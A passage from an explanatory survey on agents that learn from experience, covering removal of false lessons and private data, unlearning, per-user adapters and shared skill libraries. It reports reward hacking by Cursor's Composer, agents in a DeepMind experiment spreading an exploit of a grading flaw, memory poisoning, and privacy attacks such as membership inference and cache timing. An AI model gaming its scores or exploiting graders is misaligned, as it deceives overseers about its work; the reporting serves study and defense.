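Saleh and colleagues used provenance records to find every summary that drew on the deleted message, then deleted those summaries and rebuilt them from the remaining messages. The model then never recovered the secret. But their software had a complete record of every source, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what such a method can do. A real record may be incomplete. DeLLM, for example, doesn't link one user message to another, so it would miss the connection between "I live in Paris" and a later remark about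 running beside the Seine.

Copies of a bad lesson can also be in many places. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons, shared stores and audit records. Other copies of the same model may have received the lesson too. Ohrimenko found that deletion in commercial products missed some copies. After a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, Copilot still mentioned it because it remained in the chat history.

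Deleting a suspect note immediately can make tracing harder, because the search starts from that note. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating it and recording its links before deleting anything. Some stores keep old versions permanently. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, Kumiho, that leaves withdrawn memories out of normal searches but retains them for audits. Keeping old versions is useful for a false lesson, which developers may want to investigate, but unsuitable for a secret that a user wants erased.

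### Cleaning up a running session

If the lesson is only in the context, ending the session removes it, along with everything else in the context. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested a policy of asking a question again in a fresh context whenever a model had reversed its answer. Across two small models, this reduced the false answers that persisted from 2 to 0 out of 200. But in a separate set of conversations that had corrected the model, it reduced right answers from 163 to 0 out of 200.

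A user can instead correct the lesson and continue, but the original statement may still influence the model. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used short texts that put a meeting on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of nine models, Thursday was still more probable than in a comparison text that mentioned Thursday for a different event. The odds of Thursday against Monday were about 2 to 10 times higher. The correction therefore did not fully cancel the first statement, though this doesn't mean that the models usually gave the wrong day.

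Deleting a note from the external store doesn't remove it from a session that has already read it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, found that agents revealed the deleted information as often as if nobody had deleted it, because it remained in the session's summaries, plans and KV cache. Removing the original text from the session worked better but still missed paraphrases. In 80 percent of episodes in one test, agents kept acting on a preference that the user had withdrawn, although they never repeated its wording.

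Yao and colleagues undo the effects of unwanted text by replaying part of the session. The software restores the state from just before the text arrived, removes the text and reruns the session from that point. If the text entered at step τ of T, the software repeats T − τ + 1 steps, so removing text that entered at step 181 of 200 means repeating 20 steps. With three models of seven or eight billion weights, replay left no more trace of the text than restarting the whole session and processed as few as a ninth of the tokens.

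Replay reruns a session without the wrong or poisoned text, which requires a log of the session and a state saved before the text arrived. If the model always responds to the same input in the same way and the software can reproduce the results of its tools, the agent ends up in exactly the state it would be in had it never seen the text. Replay can't undo actions outside the session, such as a release that customers are already using.

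Cutting pieces out of the context without replay can create new problems. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested this on coding agents. When the software deleted scattered pieces of tool output, an agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. With half the tool output deleted this way, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with eight when the software removed whole turns and left a notice of the deletion.

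### Rolling back, detaching and retraining

The most certain way to remove a lesson from the weights is rollback, or returning to weights saved before the lesson entered training. If the lesson entered in the third of ten updates, returning to the weights from the second update removes it, along with everything else the model learned in the last eight updates.

If an adapter holds the lesson, developers can detach it, but they also lose everything else the adapter learned. Giving each user a separate adapter would limit that loss to one person. Detaching works only if the adapter hasn't been merged into the model's ordinary weights. The updates that Zhang, He and colleagues make with Cortex can be merged this way, and a developer who has merged them needs a saved copy of the earlier model to go back. Cortex also trains each new update with the earlier ones in place, so removing an early update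 could disturb later ones.

After a rollback, developers can retrain on the good records from the lost weeks. This is the cleanest way to keep the rest of what the agent learned, but they have to pay for training and testing again. They can reduce that cost by dividing the training data into parts and saving the weights between parts, so they repeat only the affected part.

The hard part is finding all the bad data. Removing the note about the payment test isn't enough, because the model also learns to skip the test from every successful release that skipped it. Practice examples that a model writes for itself can contain the same lesson. When Cortex learns from a series of texts, it keeps questions about the earlier texts but not the texts themselves, and the model answers those questions again before each new update. If an earlier text taught the model something false, those answers could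 reinforce the error in every later update.

Developers therefore need provenance for weights as well as for notes, that is, a record of which records became which training examples and which update used them. They can then retrain from the last clean version, leaving out only the records that carry the lesson. If they know only the date of each update, they can roll back but can't tell which later records are safe to use again.

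Once developers delete the records used in training, they can no longer find out which update taught the model a wrong lesson, retrain on the good part of the data, or use the original record to write questions that test whether the lesson is gone. ENGRAM avoids this by archiving trained records instead of destroying them. But users sometimes want their records deleted for privacy. If developers delete a record but not what the model learned from it, the user's information may remain in the weights after the record needed to trace it is gone. If developers keep a list of which users' records went into each update, they can at least tell which versions of the model are affected after the text is deleted.

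Chen and colleagues discuss rolling back weights and detaching adapters as ways to recover, but they report no measurements of how well either works in an agent that has kept learning. Xu and colleagues list poisoning and unlearning among the limitations of their proposal that agents do more of their learning in weights.

### Correcting a lesson in the weights

Developers can also keep the trained model and try to change only the false lesson. Fact editing adjusts some of the weights so that the model answers a question differently. It suits facts with a clear replacement, such as a server's address. But as the tests of Cortex showed, a model can often state a new fact without being able to draw inferences from it. A coding agent edited this way might say that the payment test is required and still write a release script that leaves it out.

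*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows that a model can answer correctly but make wrong decisions. The researchers trained Qwen models on false statements about capital cities and then on the true ones. After the correction, the models preferred the true answer 96 to 100 percent of the time. But in a game that tested decisions, they were right only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of the time. Before the correction, they had been right 81.1 to 93.5 percent of the time. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 82.9 to 94.5 percent after the same correction training, so the earlier poisoning seems to explain the difference. The result was less clear for Llama, because correction training left even the unpoisoned models below 80 percent.

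A developer who asked the corrected models only for the capitals would have concluded that the repair had worked. For the payment test, the better check is to have the agent prepare several releases and see whether it runs the test.

### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, usually by making the unwanted answers less probable while trying to preserve its other answers. It takes less compute than retraining, but it is unclear whether it removes the knowledge or only makes the model less likely to express it.

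Most standard tests can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it, because they just question the model afterwards. *PrivUn* (2026) criticizes three widely used benchmarks for this. It notes that fine-tuning on a few of the original examples can bring the knowledge back, and that sometimes putting them in the context is enough.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) taught a Llama 2 model facts about invented authors, applied several unlearning methods, and then trained the model on the forgotten facts again. With common methods, the knowledge returned quickly. *BLADE* (2026) ran a similar test on models with one and three billion weights. Its method had done better than seven others at forgetting a small set of facts in the larger model, but retraining on the forgotten data for a single pass weakened the effect.

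Any model will learn something when it is shown the answers, so these results need a comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the data. The new method in *De-attribute to Forget* resisted relearning better than the common methods, but not as well as the retrained model.

Knowledge can also return when the new training data does not contain it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models recovered forgotten answers after fine-tuning on data that did not include those answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one case in which a small amount of harmless, loosely related text was enough. A model can't learn a particular fact from text that doesn't contain it, so the fact must still have been in the weights.

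*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why forgotten knowledge returns. Unlearning mostly changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and a method that targets these patterns significantly reduced the return of forgotten knowledge on three tests, two of which concern hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.

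This weakness matters more for an agent than for a model whose training has finished. An agent that learns in its weights trains regularly on new experience, much of it loosely related to what developers tried to remove. A few weeks of ordinary release work might bring back the habit of skipping the payment test. Researchers have mostly tested this with facts and hazardous knowledge, not lessons an agent learned from its own work, so the size of the risk is unknown. Developers can check whether removed behavior has returned by repeating their tests after each update.

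### Checks before a lesson is accepted

Since taking a lesson back is difficult, many defenses try to keep false ones out. The simplest is to save each statement with its source and what that source allows. The agent's note would then record that the user permitted one release without the payment test, on a certain date, because a server was down. Chen and colleagues describe a test, AuthMem-Bench, in which such labels reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9 percent to zero over 350 pairs of cases. The agent completed authorized tasks about as often as before.

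Software can check a memory again each time the agent retrieves or shares it, since a note that is harmless as background may be dangerous if the agent treats it as an instruction. One system in the survey, MAPLE-Guard, checks memories when agents save, retrieve and share them. It reduced the success rate of poisoning from 38.2 to 0.9 percent on one benchmark and from 34.7 to 0.2 percent on another. These figures don't measure whether it can repair what bad memories have already influenced.

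Developers can also require support from several independent sources before a lesson becomes a skill. In one small test, this rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose support came from a single group of related records. However, coordinated attackers could imitate independent sources. The test also included few harmless skills, so it is unclear how many good lessons the rule would reject.

A store that keeps only successes makes false lessons look better than they are. Chen and colleagues recommend also keeping failures, refusals and corrections, and searching them for counterexamples before applying a lesson more widely. One session in which the payment test caught a real fault would be good evidence against skipping that test.

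Training examples need the same checks, because mistakes in them are harder to remove later. A program that selects every successful release for training would include the ones that skipped the payment test, so it would also have to check how the agent achieved each result. Chen and colleagues also recommend comparing the agent's behavior with and without a proposed update on a fixed set of cases. An update that makes releases faster but stops the agent from running required tests should then fail, even if every release in the training data succeeded.

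## Can each user's experience be kept in separate weights?

A developer can keep one copy of a model for everyone and train a small adapter for each user. When a user sends a request, the software loads that user's adapter and runs the shared model with it. In principle, one user's experience cannot reach another user, and deleting a user's adapter removes what the agent learned about that person.

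Tan and colleagues proposed this design in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). They combined each adapter with retrieval from the user's history, and the combination outperformed earlier methods on all seven tasks of LaMP, a personalization benchmark. Each user in these tests did only one kind of task, such as tagging films, whereas an agent's user may want help with many.

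### How large is an adapter?

In the formula W + BA, an adapter of rank r adds r × (input width + output width) weights to each matrix it changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. Two of them are 4,096 by 4,096, two are 4,096 by 1,024, and three are 4,096 by 14,336. The input and output widths in each layer add up to 81,920, so an adapter for the whole model has 32 × 81,920 × r weights, or about 2.6 million for each unit of rank, at two bytes per weight.

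The model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves about 32 gigabytes free on a 48-gigabyte GPU. The last column shows how many adapters would fit in that space if nothing else used it.

| Rank | Weights in the adapter | Size | Adapters in 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.5 million | 21 MB | about 1,500 |
| 16 | 42 million | 84 MB | about 380 |
| 64 | 168 million | 336 MB | about 95 |

The last row matches the 0.34 gigabytes that *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) gives for a rank-64 adapter. Total storage is the size of the model plus the size of an adapter times the number of users (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). At rank 16, a million users would need about 84 terabytes, compared with 16,000 terabytes for a million full copies of the model.

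### Serving many users from one model

A GPU works efficiently when it processes many requests together, and requests with different adapters can still share most of the work. For an input x from user u, a layer computes:

output = Wx + B_u(A_u x)

*InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how serving software multiplies all users' inputs by W in one batch, then computes the small second term separately for each request. This works only if the adapters stay separate from W. If a developer merges a user's adapter into W, that user needs a full copy of the model, and their requests can't be batched with other users' requests.

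The GPU also has to hold the KV cache of every running request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a rank-16 adapter uses as much memory as 640 tokens of context. If a user's relevant notes are shorter than that, keeping them as text takes less GPU memory than loading the adapter.

Walker and Baraniuk describe an earlier system, S-LoRA, that keeps thousands of adapters in a server's ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU when needed, so they don't all have to be on the GPU at once. Copying takes time, and adapters of different ranks slow each other down when they share a GPU. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters according to their rank and popularity let the system handle up to twice as many requests.

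Smaller types of adapter also help. One type only rescales some of the model's internal values. Another shares two large random matrices among all users and trains a few short lists of numbers for each user. Walker and Baraniuk served up to 1,024 adapters of these types from one 48-gigabyte GPU. With 64 or more adapters, their system handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as it did after converting the same adapters to LoRA.

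### Which parts of a user's history does an adapter capture?

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared personal adapters with retrieval on three abilities: imitating a user's style, recalling facts the user had stated, and recognizing when the user had never mentioned something. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

To test style, Deng used 50 writers who had each published at least 50 short stories online. Deng trained a rank-64 adapter on each writer's stories, then measured the probability the model assigned to the endings of five stories kept out of training. With the adapter, each token of the real ending was typically about 1.6 times as probable as without any history. Retrieved passages raised the probability by only 6 percent, and putting the writer's full history in the context raised it by 8 percent. The adapter beat retrieval for all 50 writers.

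It is less clear that readers would notice the difference. In blind comparisons of continuations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's 59.8 percent of the time, but Amazon's Nova Premier did so only 45.9 percent of the time. The advantage in probability also almost disappeared when Deng repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To test recall of facts, Deng used a language model to generate life stories, each about 3,000 characters long, for 50 fictional people. The test included six questions per person about things in the story and six about plausible things that were not in it. The retrieval system gave the model the five closest passages, with an instruction to answer "no, we have not discussed that" if they were irrelevant. Deng tested the adapter with and without a similar instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

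| Method | Stated facts | Facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Retrieval, with the instruction to decline | 35.3 | 99.0 |
| Adapter | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Adapter, with the instruction to decline | 70.7 | 53.3 |

The adapter recalled stated facts twice as often as retrieval, although the paper's introduction gives a lower figure for the adapter, 56.3 percent. Retrieval probably scored low because it declined to answer too often, since five passages of 256 tokens could hold an entire life story. On facts never mentioned, retrieval stayed 45.7 points ahead even when the adapter had the instruction, and the gap was 79 points on Llama.

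Deng also found that recall and invention depend partly on the same weights. Zeroing the adapter's changes to one kind of attention matrix in layers 21 to 35 raised accuracy on unmentioned facts by 33 points but lowered recall of stated facts by 20. The same change in earlier layers had little effect. A developer therefore can't simply remove the part of an adapter that invents answers.

Deng's study and the later one by Fang and colleagues disagree less than Fang and colleagues suggest. They read Deng's study as concluding that weights cannot match text as a store of facts, and say their own work overturns this. They blame plain fine-tuning for earlier poor results, because their self-distilled adapters recalled recent facts better than retrieval did. But Deng's plainly fine-tuned adapters had already beaten retrieval on stated facts. Deng's task was also probably easier, because each adapter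 learned one short life story all at once instead of a long series of sessions. In both studies, adapters invented answers about things the user never said.

Deng's study and the one by Fang and colleagues differ on whether software can choose between an adapter and retrieval by reading the question. A small classifier in Deng's study could tell the two kinds of factual question apart with about 89 percent accuracy, while Fang and colleagues gained less than a point from such methods. Deng's questions may have been easier to sort, perhaps from their wording alone. One example asks which city a person lives in, and another asks whether the person has "ever mentioned" an allergy.

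### Does deleting the adapter delete the user's data?

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system designed at Microsoft AI so that each user's data can be deleted. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that holds a rank-4 adapter, a record of preferred subjects, and lists of numbers that adjust the model's style. The shared model and four shared adapters for subjects such as computer security are never trained on user data, so an operator can remove a user by deleting the folder.

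The researchers tested this with four artificial users and two models. They left out a user's folder and compared the word frequencies in the model's answers with those in the unpersonalized system's answers. A test passed if the difference was no more than twice the usual difference between two runs of the unpersonalized system. One model passed 82 percent of the tests and the other passed 89 percent. The researchers attribute the failures to random variation.

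That explanation is plausible, but the pass rate depends heavily on the chosen limit. The rates were 24 and 17 percent when the limit equaled the usual difference, and 97 and 99 percent when the limit was three times that. A stronger reason to think deletion works is that the design kept user data out of the shared weights. In the tests, there was also little sign that one user's folder affected another's answers, though the four users had different interests, which made them easy to keep apart.

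If developers also train the shared model on users' sessions, deleting a user's adapter would leave some of that user's data in the shared weights, where unlearning may hide it without removing it. Developers have a reason to train the shared model this way, because Wang, Chen and colleagues' agent learned faster when its users shared a model.

Some ways of saving space also weaken the separation between users. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) describes methods that compress a collection of adapters by storing the patterns they all share only once. Because these patterns are derived from private adapters, removing a user means computing them again. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a follow-up by Tan and colleagues in which users build their adapters from pieces of other people's. Deleting a user's own adapter would not remove any pieces that others had already copied.

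### What can someone learn from an adapter?

Anyone who obtains a personal adapter and its base model can ask the model questions about the user. Deng's adapters correctly answered most questions about stated facts with only the question in the prompt. Schneider and colleagues warn that keeping a user's information in one personal folder makes it easier to steal, and that a thief could load the folder into a public copy of the model. They recommend encrypting the folders and restricting access to them.

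An attacker can also check whether a particular text was in the training data. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, show that this works better when the attacker compares the adapted model with the public original. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

score(x) = error of the original model on x − error of the adapted model on x

A high score means training made the text x much easier to predict, so x was probably among the examples. With Llama-2, the best attacks gave a training text a higher score than a new text 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a personal adapter, x could be a sentence stating that the user has a certain illness.

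Ran and colleagues trained cautiously to avoid memorization, and they note that ten passes over the data make a model much easier to attack. Deng's adapters for the invented people were trained with twenty passes over about twelve examples each, so they might leak more. Two of four defenses, randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training and leaving some layers unchanged, reduced the leak without making the model much less useful.

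Adapters still appear to leak less than full fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that, on the same model, identified 83 percent of the training texts after full fine-tuning but only 1.5 percent after LoRA training. These figures count only confident identifications, with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, so they don't contradict Ran and colleagues' finding. An attacker may get useful hints about many of an adapter's training texts but be nearly certain about very few.

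An attacker can learn something about an adapter's training data from the model's answers to unrelated questions. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights, each on medical text, code, mathematics, non-English text or stories. The models then answered neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." From these answers alone, a classifier identified the subject of the training data 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The classifier's own training included no adapter trained on the same dataset. The sample is small, and the subject of the data is much less sensitive than a fact about a person.

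### When one user's cache reaches another

The same words produce different keys and values under different adapters, so software that reuses KV caches between requests has to keep the caches separate for each adapter, as well as the weights.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that serving software sometimes fails to keep different adapters' caches separate. The serving program vLLM separates caches by adapter on each machine. But operators can add a larger cache that many machines share, and the three connectors the researchers examined looked up entries in it by text and basic model details, not by adapter. If two users' requests started with the same instructions, the second user's model could continue from a cache computed with the first user's adapter. This could happen without an attacker, and the software reported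 no error. In experiments, such mix-ups lowered accuracy from 94 to 64 percent.

The shared cache also ignored a setting meant to stop customers from reusing each other's entries. A cached prompt gets a faster reply, so an attacker could send likely prompts and time the responses to find out which one the victim had sent. This worked 93 percent of the time when the victim's prompt was on the attacker's list. Song and colleagues fixed both problems by adding the missing details to the lookup, which changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds.

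A related flaw in vLLM did require an attacker. According to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could write a prompt that made the software reuse a cache computed from different text.

### What happens when the base model changes?

An adapter corrects one particular set of weights. It doesn't fit a new model whose matrices have different sizes. If the sizes match, the software can load the adapter, but the weights it was meant to correct have changed. Ran and colleagues say that an adapter must be used with its own base model. Schneider and colleagues' design requires new personal adapters whenever the base model is replaced, but they did not test an old adapter on a new model, and they leave open whether a stolen one would work there.

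Replacing every adapter takes a lot of computing. Each of Deng's adapters took up to ten minutes to train on one GPU. At ten minutes each, adapters for a million users would take about 167,000 GPU-hours, or a week on a thousand GPUs. Deng's users had very short histories, so adapters for users with longer histories could take more time. With a hypernetwork, developers wouldn't have to train each adapter, but they would have to retrain the hypernetwork.

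Rebuilding the adapters also requires the original records, so personal adapters don't remove the need to store private text. A new adapter also may not behave like the old one. Deng used the same data and training method on Qwen and Llama, and the advantage in style appeared only on Qwen.

### Can personal training change other behavior?

A LoRA adapter affects every output, including those unrelated to its user. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained adapters on facts about 20 artificial users and measured how well the model predicted unrelated text. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, not trained to follow instructions, the average prediction error more than tripled.

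Personal adapters did much less harm in stronger models. Li trained them for four instruction-following models with three to eight billion weights, then asked questions that required some reasoning about the user. The adapters improved the answers on average and made them worse for at most 20 percent of users, compared with 85 percent in the small model.

Li proposes storing each user's facts in a lookup table inside the model instead. The model reads a row of the table only when certain words appear, so a new fact leaves almost all other text unaffected, and each user needs only about 88 kilobytes. However, the model must have such a table from its original training. (Li calls this type of model an Engram, but it is unrelated to the company Engram and to Yang and colleagues' system.)

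Training separate weights for each user can also make a model stop following instructions. Deng trained adapters on real product reviews and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. About a fifth of the answers broke the required format, for example by giving a fraction such as "4/5" or drifting onto another topic. Only 31.5 percent of the ratings were correct, while always answering 5 would have scored 59.5 percent. Deng reports that accuracy rose to 100 percent when the software allowed only the digits 1 to 5, and concludes that the adapters had learned the ratings but had stopped following instructions. However, only 34.2 percent of the answers were correct even when Deng accepted ratings in the wrong format, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

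Neither Deng nor Schneider and colleagues measured whether personal training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests or makes it flatter users more. Both are plausible. Schneider and colleagues train each personal adapter to favor whichever of two answers suits the user, and some users prefer agreement to correction. Refusals depend on the same shared weights that an adapter modifies, and the broken rating format shows that training on harmless personal data can disrupt behavior nobody meant to change. Testing one user's adapter would not show whether other users' adapters have these problems, because each has different training data.

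## How can many copies of one model share what one of them has learned?

Thousands of copies of a model can work at the same time, but by default whatever one copy learns stays in its own session or in its user's files. If the online shop's coding agent discovers that a popular build tool fails when a folder name contains a space, the copies working for other companies have to discover it again. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillClaw* that users' tasks overlap, so their agents keep making the same mistakes and finding the same fixes.

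Software can save one copy's lesson in a text store that every copy searches, or developers can train the lesson into the model and send the new weights to every copy. As with a single agent's experience, text is quicker to save and easier to move to another model, while a lesson in the weights can be used without a search. Sharing also spreads the cost of training over many users.

### Training every copy on everyone's sessions

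Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its Composer model on live use. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and Cursor turns those responses into scores for reinforcement learning. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and uses the scores to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours.

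The short cycle helps because the model trains almost entirely on sessions from its current version. Sessions from older versions would make training harder and could push a behavior past the point where it helps. Cursor trains on real users because it finds them much harder to simulate than the computer where the agent runs commands. But users' reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

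Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give neither the underlying rates nor the number of users, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The figures also describe an old model, because Cursor has since released a newer one (*Introducing Composer 2.5*).

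This kind of training probably shares common habits better than single discoveries. A habit that annoys thousands of users produces a consistent signal, but one copy's discovery about folder names is only a few lines among billions of tokens, so the update may barely reflect it.

Composer also learned to avoid low scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by scoring those commands as failures. Later, the model began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the scoring again.

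Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain in live training because users who need working code will object, while a simulated test gives a model that cheats a higher score. But objections help only if they affect the score, and in both cases the scoring rewarded the wrong behavior until Cursor changed it.

### Merging sessions into one skill library

SkillClaw shares lessons as text. It connects many users' copies of OpenClaw, a personal agent, to one library of skill files. During the day, it uploads each full session, including the user's requests and replies, the agent's commands and the results. At night, it groups the sessions by the skill they used. If the same skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the two sessions can show where the skill's instructions fail.

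A language model, called the evolver, reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It leaves the parts of a skill that successful sessions relied on unchanged and corrects the parts that failed. The software then runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, on users' idle computers, and a model compares the results. The new version goes to all users the next morning only if it did better.

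Ma and colleagues tested this for six days with eight simulated users and Qwen3-Max, on tasks from the WildClawBench benchmark. The table shows scores out of 100 for the four categories they reported.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0 | 60.3 | Day 2, after the evolver rewrote one skill as ordered steps |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7 | 34.6 | Day 2, after a new skill told agents to check that a file exists before opening it, and day 4, with no change to the skills |
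| Creative work | 11.6 | 21.8 | Day 2, after a new skill told agents to check their input files and folders |
| Safety | 24.0 | 32.0 | Day 5, with no change to the skills |

The results are weaker than they look. All of the gain in safety, and more than a third of the gain in search, appeared on days when the agents had the same skills as the day before. Scores therefore vary by several points between runs, and the nightly comparison could accept a bad skill by chance. Ma and colleagues' argument that the library cannot get worse, because it admits only improvements, holds only if the comparison is reliable.

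The agents also learned from the same benchmark they were scored on, so some lessons may be specific to its folders and tools. The experiment had no comparison group in which each agent learned only from its own user's sessions, so it does not show how much sharing helped.

In a smaller test with three requests, one night of revision raised the average score from 30.4 to 72.5 percent. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 percent, because the agents had only lacked details such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines, which took more reasoning, rose from 41.1 to 48.0 percent.

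### Lessons that move between agent systems

Agents also differ in the software around the model. In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a text store that agents with different software can share. They had a model write short lessons from the logs of about 7,500 general tasks and from about 3,000 records of software work. Each lesson describes a type of problem, the steps that solved it and sometimes how an attempt can fail, but leaves out details of the system it came from.

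Two helper agents, called the student and the teacher, fetch the lessons. The student looks for an overall plan that suits the task. The teacher reads a record of the working agent's first attempt, looks for mistakes, and searches for lessons about the steps where it finds them. The working agent then tries again with their advice. Neither helper knows whether the first attempt was right.

On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, the store raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 55.2 to 61.2 percent in the agent system smolagents. Part of this gain came from the second attempt. When the researchers kept the helpers but switched off the search for lessons, the agent scored 57.6 percent, so the lessons added about 3.6 points, or six tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks agents to repair faults in real software, the store raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 24.3 to 28.3 percent in the agent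 system OpenHands.

The paper's summary also reports a gain of 18.7 points on GAIA, but that figure compares one try without the store to three tries with it. With three tries each, the success rate was 68.5 percent without the store and 73.9 percent with it.

Shared lessons prevented some failures and caused others. With the store, GPT-4.1 solved 25 GAIA tasks it had failed before, but failed 15 it had previously solved.

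### When a lesson is private or wrong for someone else

SkillClaw uploads whole sessions, which can contain passwords, customer names and unreleased code. No step in its published algorithm removes these details. The evolver's instructions tell it to keep server addresses, port numbers and exact formats, and describe these as a skill's core value. Keeping them makes sense when all users work in the same environment. But if the online shop shared a library with a competitor, the address of its orders database could end up in the competitor's skill file. That would expose a private detail and give the competitor's agent an address it could not use.

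Weight updates carry a similar risk. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss how Cursor protects private code in its training. People can at least search a text library for names and addresses before they share it.

A lesson can also be harmless to share but wrong for the person who receives it. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. Software revised a skill file for handling PDFs, using the experience of one role at a time. When each role used its own version, the revised file raised project managers' results by 11.7 points and data scientists' by 6.2. When the roles swapped files, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because project managers mostly summarize PDFs for executives, while data scientists extract data from them.

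Skills that the researchers developed from several models' combined records reached 73.1 percent on new tasks, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills from any single model's records. Different models make different mistakes on the same job, so combining their records may help to separate advice about the job from one model's quirks.

More varied experience does not always help, though. Belikova and colleagues compared five systems that write skills from experience. With varied experience, one system's score on new tasks rose by 18.0 points, but another's fell by 3.9. With narrow experience, the second system's score rose by 14.9 points on the tasks it learned from and fell by 2.7 on new ones.

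These results suggest pooling lessons from many models but keeping lessons about different kinds of work separate. In a text store, each lesson can be labeled with the role or software it applies to. If the lessons are stored in weights, the model has to learn during training when each one applies, or developers have to train separate versions. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and types of work.

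### How one error reaches every copy

A shared error can spread within minutes. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics and shared their findings in a library. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the program that graded the answers. Over the next 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it spread through the library, and the agents used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the method under competitive pressure.

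Filtering by score would not have stopped this, because the trick raised the scores. SkillClaw's nightly comparison has the same weakness. If the model that judges the results mistakenly rates a new skill as better, the software will send that skill to everyone. Cursor's tests before each release can catch a drop in measured ability, but they may miss a change that nobody thought to measure, such as an agent asking too many questions.

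Sharing makes some errors easier to notice and fix. A fault that affects every user soon leaves a clear pattern in the data, and a company that can release a new model every five hours can send out a correction just as fast. A bad text lesson is also easier to remove from one central library than from thousands of separate ones, although copies of it and lessons derived from it may remain elsewhere.

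### Filtering before and after sharing

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how software can keep filtering a text store after lessons have entered it. In its system, built for a single agent's experience, a language model first checks whether each new lesson is accurate and useful, and the software drops near-duplicates. While the agent is working, the system saves lessons only from successful attempts, because one failed attempt often gives too little information to explain the failure. After a failure, the agent can suggest a lesson and try again up to three times, and the system saves the lesson only if a new attempt works.

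The software also counts how often the agent retrieves each lesson (f) and how many of those tasks succeed (u). It deletes a lesson when:

f ≥ α and u / f ≤ β

Here α is the minimum number of times a lesson must be retrieved before the software evaluates it, and β is the lowest acceptable success rate. On AppWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 15.0 percent of tasks without memory, 17.1 percent with a fixed set of lessons and 24.7 percent with a set that the software kept updating. The updated set also gained lessons from the test tasks during the run, so filtering explains only part of the difference.

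A store with many users would collect these counts much faster than one agent could, but a single success rate doesn't show how a lesson's results differ between users. The rule would keep a lesson that helps most project managers but misleads a few data scientists. It might delete a lesson that only a few users need, because others retrieve it for the wrong tasks. It would also have kept the grading trick in the DeepMind experiment, since nearly every agent that used it appeared to succeed.

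Agent KB does more of its filtering when an agent is about to use a lesson. The helpers adapt each lesson to the current task, and the October 2025 version of the paper adds a "disagreement gate" to keep retrieved advice from disrupting the agent's own reasoning. Checking at this stage suits advice that is right only in some settings, because the setting is known by then. Tang and colleagues report that the gate helps with this problem, but a gate that compares advice with the agent's own reasoning may also reject a lesson that would have corrected that reasoning.

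### Could goals or values spread between copies?

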